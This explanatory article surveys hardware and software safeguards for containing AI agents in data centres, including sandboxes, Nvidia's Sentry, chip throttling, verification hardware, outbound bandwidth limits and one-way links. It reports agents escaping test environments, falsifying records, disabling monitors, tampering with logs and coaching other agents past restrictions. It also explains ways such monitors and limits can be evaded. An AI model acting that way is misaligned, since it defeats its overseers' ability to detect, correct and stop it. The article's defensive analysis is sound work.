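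The sponsors respond that orders need not be all or nothing. The bill directs the Secretary to consider slowing a model, disabling one capability, or moving users to a backup or an earlier version, and to take account of the risk to critical infrastructure. Lieu argues that the alternative is worse, pointing to June 12, when the Commerce Department used an export control order, a tool meant for trade, that led to Anthropic's two most powerful models going offline. He says the government had no option between doing nothing and a shutdown with worldwide effects. Graduated measures reduce the harm only if users have prepared for them, and an earlier model is a useful fallback only if it doesn't have the same fault.

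The hardest dispute is over who should decide when to use the switch. Vermeer argues that a company has little reason to use it if it is not liable for the damage it fails to prevent, because shutting down a data centre also stops the work of paying customers. Government officials do not have that conflict of interest, but they know less about the system and would probably act more slowly. OpenAI's staff hesitated in June and again in September, when only an internal test or training run was at stake, and an operator with millions of customers would have more reason to wait.

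Deciding in advance when to stop a model avoids some of this. Engineers set a reactor's trip limits long before an emergency, when they have time to argue about the consequences of false alarms. A company and its regulator could likewise agree on which events stop a model automatically. This works for events defined clearly enough for a monitor to detect, such as traffic leaving a network that should be closed, but much less well for "loss of control" in general.

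A kill switch also acts later than an interlock, because someone or something first has to detect the danger. OpenAI's agents were on the internet for 11 days in July before the alert that led to their shutdown, and even an instant switch would not have helped before that alert. The payment device, by contrast, limits the loss during such a delay. IT Brew also raises the question of whether an agent that can escape its restrictions could disable its own switch. That depends on where the switch is, and chip makers have begun to offer places outside the agent's software, such as Nvidia's Sentry, launched on September 28.

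## Hardware safeguards for AI data centres, 2023–2026

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that run large AI models, launched Sentry after AI agents broke out of test environments at other companies. Sentry monitors an agent from a separate processor. Researchers have proposed other safeguards, some inside the AI chip and some on the cables that leave the data centre. Most of these designs include software, so each one has to be judged by what it senses, what makes the decision, what it can stop and who can change it.

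### OpenShell

Sentry is the second layer of Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform. The first layer, OpenShell, is free software that keeps an agent inside limits set by its owner. Nvidia's launch post (2026) compares this approach to that of web browsers, which made the internet safer by no longer trusting the code in web pages rather than by asking web developers to promise good behaviour.

In *Airlock* (2026), Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues describe how OpenShell works. The agent runs in a sandbox with a small program called the broker. When the agent tries to open a network connection, the broker intercepts the attempt and passes it to the supervisor, a program in a separate container. Containers isolate programs from one another on the same computer, but the programs usually share the kernel, the core of the operating system. The supervisor checks the request against the owner's rules.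 If they allow it, the supervisor opens the connection itself and adds any password or key the service requires, so the agent can use an account without holding its credentials. An outer barrier blocks every other network route out of the sandbox.

OpenShell refuses access unless a rule permits it. It enforces the rules outside the agent's own process, where Nvidia says the model's output cannot influence them. According to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch*, the supervisor can also use formal logic to verify which permissions the rules give an agent. This could reveal permissions that look harmless individually but are dangerous together.

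A check in software outside the agent is much better than one inside the agent's program, but the outside software can have faults too. In August 2026, CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-65093* (2026) listed a flaw in OpenShell, rated 9.9 out of 10 for severity, that could let an attacker escape the sandbox.

Even a faultless sandbox would leave some routes open. *What OpenShell Gets Right, What NemoClaw Still Can't Fix*, by the security company Trend Micro, praises the design but objects that it does not inspect what agents tell one another through their tools. An agent that has gone wrong can therefore mislead others through permitted messages. Trend Micro sells competing protection, but the July incident at OpenAI, in which agents told others how to get past a restriction, supports its point.

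### Two virtual machines on one chip

A supervisor that shares a kernel with the agent is safe only as long as the agent cannot take over the kernel. Abdollahi and colleagues at Imperial College London and Microsoft built a version of OpenShell that does not need this assumption. It runs the agent and the supervisor in separate virtual machines and uses a feature of Arm processors to keep each machine's memory private, even from the software that runs the whole computer.

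The agent's virtual machine has only two channels to the outside, one for network connections and one for files, and both lead to the supervisor's machine. Abdollahi and colleagues assume that the agent has taken complete control of its own machine and that the host computer may be helping it. Even then, the supervisor's rules should hold. The supervisor also sends evidence of its log to an outside ledger, so that anyone who later takes over the supervisor cannot secretly rewrite earlier entries.

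On a development board that approximates the new hardware, the data rate between the two machines was 51% to 70% lower than between two programs in the same machine. The added delay for short messages and the loss of file performance stayed under 15% overall, although the loss was larger for small file writes. Abdollahi and colleagues argue that this would have little effect on typical agent tasks, which is plausible because an agent spends much of its time waiting for its model.

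These safeguards are not claimed to stop an agent from misusing a service the rules allow, or to remove every hidden channel. For example, an agent and a dishonest host might still communicate through the timing of certain operations. The guarantee also requires the supervisor, its operating system and the processor's firmware (the built-in code that runs the hardware) to handle hostile requests correctly. That is less code to trust than before, but still too much for anyone to call it plausibly perfect in Littlewood and Rushby's sense.

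### Sentry

Sentry goes further by moving the safeguard to another processor, the BlueField-4, which handles a server's network traffic. The agent's harness and tools run on the server's main processor, while the model usually runs on other chips. An agent needs a reply from its model to choose each step, and in Nvidia's design the only path to the model passes through the BlueField-4. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) reports that Sentry can quarantine and stop an agent that tries to cross its software boundary. An agent cannot plan anything new without its model, but a program it has already started might keep running unless Sentry stops that too.

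Sentry's gateway inspects the messages between the agent and the outside, and another component reads the server's memory directly. Neither relies on the agent's records, which some of OpenAI's agents had falsified. The monitor can still misinterpret what it reads in memory, because a compromised operating system may have arranged the data to look normal.

In October Nvidia (2026) described Sentry as a "security software framework". According to the post's AI-generated summary, the gateway decrypts the agent's traffic and compares it with written rules, and AI models classify the messages to detect changes in behaviour. A rule that blocks an address is easy to test, but a classifier is learned software, as opaque as the model it guards, and an agent may find wording that the classifier does not flag.

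| Design | What it senses | What makes the decision | What it can stop | What separates it from the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenShell | Network requests and file access | A program applying the owner's rules | Connections and file access that the rules forbid | The operating system |
| Airlock | The same, as they leave the agent's virtual machine | The same program, in its own virtual machine | The same | The processor and its firmware |
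| Sentry | Network traffic and the server's memory | A program applying the owner's rules, apparently with AI classifiers | The agent's access to its model, tools and data | A second processor |

None of the three is strictly an interlock, because a program decides whether to allow the action. Sentry most resembles the separate safety computer of a factory or power station. It is largely independent of the agent, since it has its own sensors, logic and means of stopping it. But owners must be able to change Sentry's rules when they give agents new work, and an attacker who controls the administrator's computer could use the same access. The Triton malware reached a plant's safety controllers this way.

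The safeguard must also be present on every system the agent can reach. Nvidia says every computing and storage system in its Vera Rubin platform contains a BlueField-4, but many data centres will also have older servers or other makers' equipment. An agent that reached such a system would no longer have Sentry in its path.

Independent tests of Sentry are hard to find. Nvidia claims it can contain an agent within milliseconds, but HotHardware noted at the launch that the company had given few details of what this meant. The claim also refers to the time from detection to containment, and faster containment would not shorten a delay in detection like OpenAI's in July.

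Faster detection would mean acting on weaker signs, which causes false alarms. Suppose that the agents in a data centre send 10 million messages a day and that one of these is the start of a real escape. A classifier that catches it but also flags 1 harmless message in 10,000 produces

10,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 1,000

false alarms for one real one. Owners would soon switch off a safeguard that stopped an agent each time. They could have the classifier only raise an alert and leave the stopping to fixed rules. *Vera BlueField-4 STX*, an independent technical note, describes both options, since the processor can notify an outside security system or refuse the request itself.

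### Slowing the chip down

A safeguard could also respond to a doubtful alarm by slowing the model instead of stopping it. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (July 2026), Ma and Forzani proposed building this response into AI chips. They argue that a complete shutdown suits only certain and severe threats, and that most signs of AI misconduct are ambiguous.

One method restricts the chip's memory. An AI chip keeps recently used data in a cache, a small, fast memory close to the circuits that do the calculations. A language model depends on the cache differently in each of its two stages. When it reads a prompt, it processes many words at once and reuses the same data, so it needs a large cache. When it writes the answer, it produces one piece of a word at a time and does little calculation on each item of data it fetches, so any delay in fetching slows it down.

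Ma and Forzani simulated a range of restrictions and chose four. The table shows how much typical calculations in each stage slowed when the resource fell to one-eighth of normal or the delay rose to eight times normal.

| Restriction | Loss of speed when reading a prompt | Loss of speed when writing an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller cache | 80% | 3% |
| Longer delay before the cache responds | 3% | 80% |
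| Fewer responses from the cache per second | 66% | 19% |
| Fewer simultaneous accesses to the memory shared within each core | 63% | 17% |

To slow both stages substantially, a chip therefore needs at least two of these controls. Each would add about 10,000 one-bit storage cells or fewer, which is negligible on a chip with billions of transistors. The slowest control took about 80,000 clock cycles to have its full effect, or 57 millionths of a second at the simulated chip's speed. (The paper gives about 50 milliseconds, which seems to be a slip.)

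The restrictions slowed the language model much more than they slowed most of six other programs, such as graphics and scientific calculations. Switching off some of the chip's cores, by contrast, slowed everything. With the restrictions, a data centre could therefore slow a suspect model without stopping unrelated work on the same chip.

All these results come from a simulation of Nvidia's A100, a chip introduced in 2020, and nobody has yet measured them on a chip with the controls built in. Ma and Forzani expect the pattern to hold on newer chips, because those also depend on caches and shared memory, but the size of the effect may differ.

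An 80% loss of speed makes an hour's work take five hours. In September, OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop a run after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. At one-fifth speed, the agent could have done only about half an hour's normal work in that time, if the model's speed was what limited it. The slowdown would help against an attack that takes thousands of steps, but would do little against a single command that deletes a database, because the command would arrive only a few seconds later.

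Ma and Forzani leave detection to others. The signal to slow down could come from a detector on the chip, which would require better methods for understanding what a model is doing, or from an outside authority that signs its orders cryptographically. Ma and Forzani assume that software on the computer cannot reach the controls, but an attacker who blocks an outside order before it reaches the chip leaves the model running at full speed. To prevent this, the chip could run fast only while it kept receiving permission, as with a fail-safe stop for training runs.

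### Guarantees between rivals

The safeguards described so far protect a chip's owner from an AI. Other proposals address the possibility that the owner might cheat. For example, if several countries agreed not to train models above a certain size, each would want evidence that the others were complying, but none would want to let foreign inspectors examine its models.

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a study for the British research agency ARIA, propose adding two parts to each AI chip:

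- A guarantee processor monitors what the chip does and checks it against agreed rules, such as a limit on the total number of calculations in a training run. It reports only whether the chip complied, so the owner's data stay private.
- A secure enclosure protects the chip and the guarantee processor from physical tampering.

If the parties only want to verify what a chip has done, the enclosure just needs to show signs of tampering. Inspectors can then examine a random sample of chips. If somebody has tampered with 1% of a country's chips, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. The same sample would probably miss tampering with 1 chip in 10,000, but so few chips would be of little use for training a large model.

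A promise about the future requires more than evidence of tampering, because an owner who has decided to break the agreement no longer cares about leaving traces. For this case, Petrie and Aarne want an enclosure that permanently disables the chip before an intruder can bypass the rules or extract its secret keys.

In the strongest version, called the interlock-based design, the guarantee processor is in the path of the chip's data. One way to do this is to modify the network interface controller, which connects the chip to others. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data continually, so a chip cannot take part unless the guarantee processor lets its data through. The guarantee processor examines the data directly, so it doesn't have to rely on anything that happens inside the AI chip.

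The guarantee processor is only partly a hardware interlock. Data physically have to pass through it, as current in a microwave oven has to pass through the door switch. The switch needs no updates because the danger it guards against does not change. In the guarantee processor, however, a program sets the condition for letting data through, and Petrie and Aarne want that condition to be changeable because nobody knows which rules will be needed in ten years.

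Petrie and Aarne wanted the system ready for large-scale use by 2027. They estimated that adding it to all the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for the most advanced work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years after that. If manufacturers started at the end of 2026, chips with built-in guarantees would replace the others between 2030 and 2034. Ma and Forzani, citing a 2026 survey of hardware controls, argue that controls meant to enforce rules are mostly still policy proposals, not designs that an engineer could build.

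### Limits on outgoing data

A much simpler safeguard uses the size of a model. A model consists of its weights, the numbers that training has set, and for a large model these can fill a terabyte or more. A thief, or a model trying to copy itself, has to send all of them out of the data centre. Over a connection limited to one megabit per second, a terabyte takes

8,000,000,000,000 bits / 1,000,000 bits per second = 8,000,000 seconds,

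or about 93 days. The safeguard does not need to recognise weights or detect bad intentions. It only slows everything down enough for somebody to notice.

A thief could cut the 93 days to 23 by compressing the weights to 4 bits per number instead of 16. This usually makes a model only a little worse. The limit must also apply to the total traffic across all outgoing connections. If ten connections each had a limit of one megabit, a thief could send a different tenth of the model through each and finish in about nine days.

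The main difficulty is that answers to customers use the same connections. In the table, each user is assumed to receive 40 words a second, at 48 bits a word.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to send one terabyte | Users the connection can serve at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | About 500 |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | About 50,000 |
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | About 5 million |

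A low limit therefore suits a research cluster or a store of unreleased models much better than a popular chatbot. A company that serves millions of people could still apply a strict limit to the computers that hold the full weights and let only finished text leave through a separate gateway. The gateway would then have to distinguish real text from weights disguised as text.

Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun limiting how fast data could leave the systems that held its model weights. It called these controls preliminary and expected to tighten them enough to make it very hard to steal the weights unnoticed.

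How hard a bandwidth limit is to bypass depends on how a company sets it. In most networks, the limit is a router setting that someone with administrator privileges can raise. OpenAI's agents gained such privileges over a research cluster in July. A cable and connector that physically cannot carry more than one megabit per second would enforce the limit regardless of who had those privileges.

Rate limits on outgoing data do not protect small secrets. At one megabit per second, a 100-character password can be sent in less than a millisecond, and the commands that agents used to break into Hugging Face would also have fitted easily within that limit.

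### One-way links and unplugged cables

A one-way data diode that points into the data centre keeps small secrets from leaving as well as large ones, because it lets data flow only inward. It suits storing weights or training on a fixed collection of text. It cannot send answers to customers, so a company that sells access to its model would need a separate outbound connection and would have to focus its safeguards there.

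A data diode that only lets data out can protect logs. Abdollahi and colleagues say that reviews of recent incidents found agents disabling monitors and tampering with logs. If each log entry crosses a one-way link to a separate computer, an agent can still send false entries or stop sending them, but it cannot change entries that have already arrived. An alarm can be triggered if entries suddenly stop.

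The receiver on a one-way link cannot request a lost message again, so senders usually transmit everything more than once. If 1 message in 100 is lost and losses are independent, sending each message three times reduces the loss rate to 1 in a million but triples the traffic.

The most complete barrier is having no network connection. A data centre can install a relay that cuts its network link, and can make the relay fail-safe by using current to hold it closed, so that losing the current also cuts the link. Guillotine, a 2025 research proposal, would combine specialised isolation software and hardware with such physical measures. Disconnection does not stop the model from running, and it shuts out staff who manage the computers remotely, so they need a way to work on site.

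### Objections and replies

Much of this hardware is arguably software. Sentry is a program, Airlock depends on modified firmware, and the rules in a guarantee processor are code. Separation is still valuable without a physical switch, because an agent that takes over its own server has to find a second fault, in a different processor, to change Sentry. Many chips also run only firmware with the manufacturer's cryptographic signature, and some block a return to an older version with a known flaw.

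A signature shows who approved the code, not that the code is correct. The signature check can also be defeated. Petrie and Aarne describe an attack in which someone with access to the hardware disturbs the chip's voltage at the moment it checks the signature, so that it accepts unauthorised firmware. An AI on a network could not easily do this, but a government that has the chips could, which is why the guarantees between rivals need an enclosure and Sentry may not need one.

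Another problem is that one company may supply both the guarded part and the guard. In Nvidia's design, the company makes the main processor as well as the BlueField-4, OpenShell and Sentry. Kerravala (2026), in *Nvidia built the AI factory*, recalls that in 2025 researchers disclosed a critical flaw in another Nvidia product that let programs escape from their containers. He considers such a flaw a risk to the whole industry because so many AI systems use Nvidia's code. A stolen signing key or a bad update could affect both the agent's server and its guard. Buyers can reduce the risk of such common-cause failures. OpenShell's code is public and runs on other makers' processors, and buyers could place a firewall from another supplier behind Sentry, much as Airbus used two different types of flight computer.

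Supply chains create a similar weakness before the equipment is switched on. Someone could divert chips before a factory adds the guarantee processor, or replace the processor on the way to the data centre. Building the processor into the main chip makes both harder, but also makes the processor harder for outsiders to inspect. Petrie and Aarne suggest putting it in a separate block of the chip, with a published design.

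The cost of hardware safeguards is less of an obstacle than it may appear. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that developers would accept an extra 1% to 2% on the cost of a data centre in ordinary circumstances, 5% to satisfy a regulation, and 20% with high-level support. For a $10 billion data centre, that is between $100 million and $2 billion. The lower figure is small compared with the price of a stolen model, but safeguards also reduce speed and cause false alarms, and these effects are harder to estimate in advance.

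The most serious objection to any control that an outsider can operate is that governments could misuse it. A state that can slow a dangerous model can also slow a foreign competitor's model or a critic's, and a criminal who steals the state's key can slow every chip at once. Petrie and Aarne would publish the design so that others could look for hidden surveillance, and would require several parties to approve any change to the rules. If four out of five governments had to agree, no single government could add a restriction, but any two could block an urgent repair. A reactor's voting channels involve the same compromise. A data diode or a slow cable avoids the problem of misuse by outsiders because nobody outside the building can operate it.

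New designs cannot protect chips that companies have already bought. Ma and Forzani's controls require changes to the chip, and Sentry requires a BlueField-4. Petrie and Aarne suggest replacing the network controller on existing equipment. This would be quicker than waiting for new chips, but an attacker could more easily separate an added part from the chip it guards. One-way links, relays on network cables and limits on outgoing data work with chips of any age.
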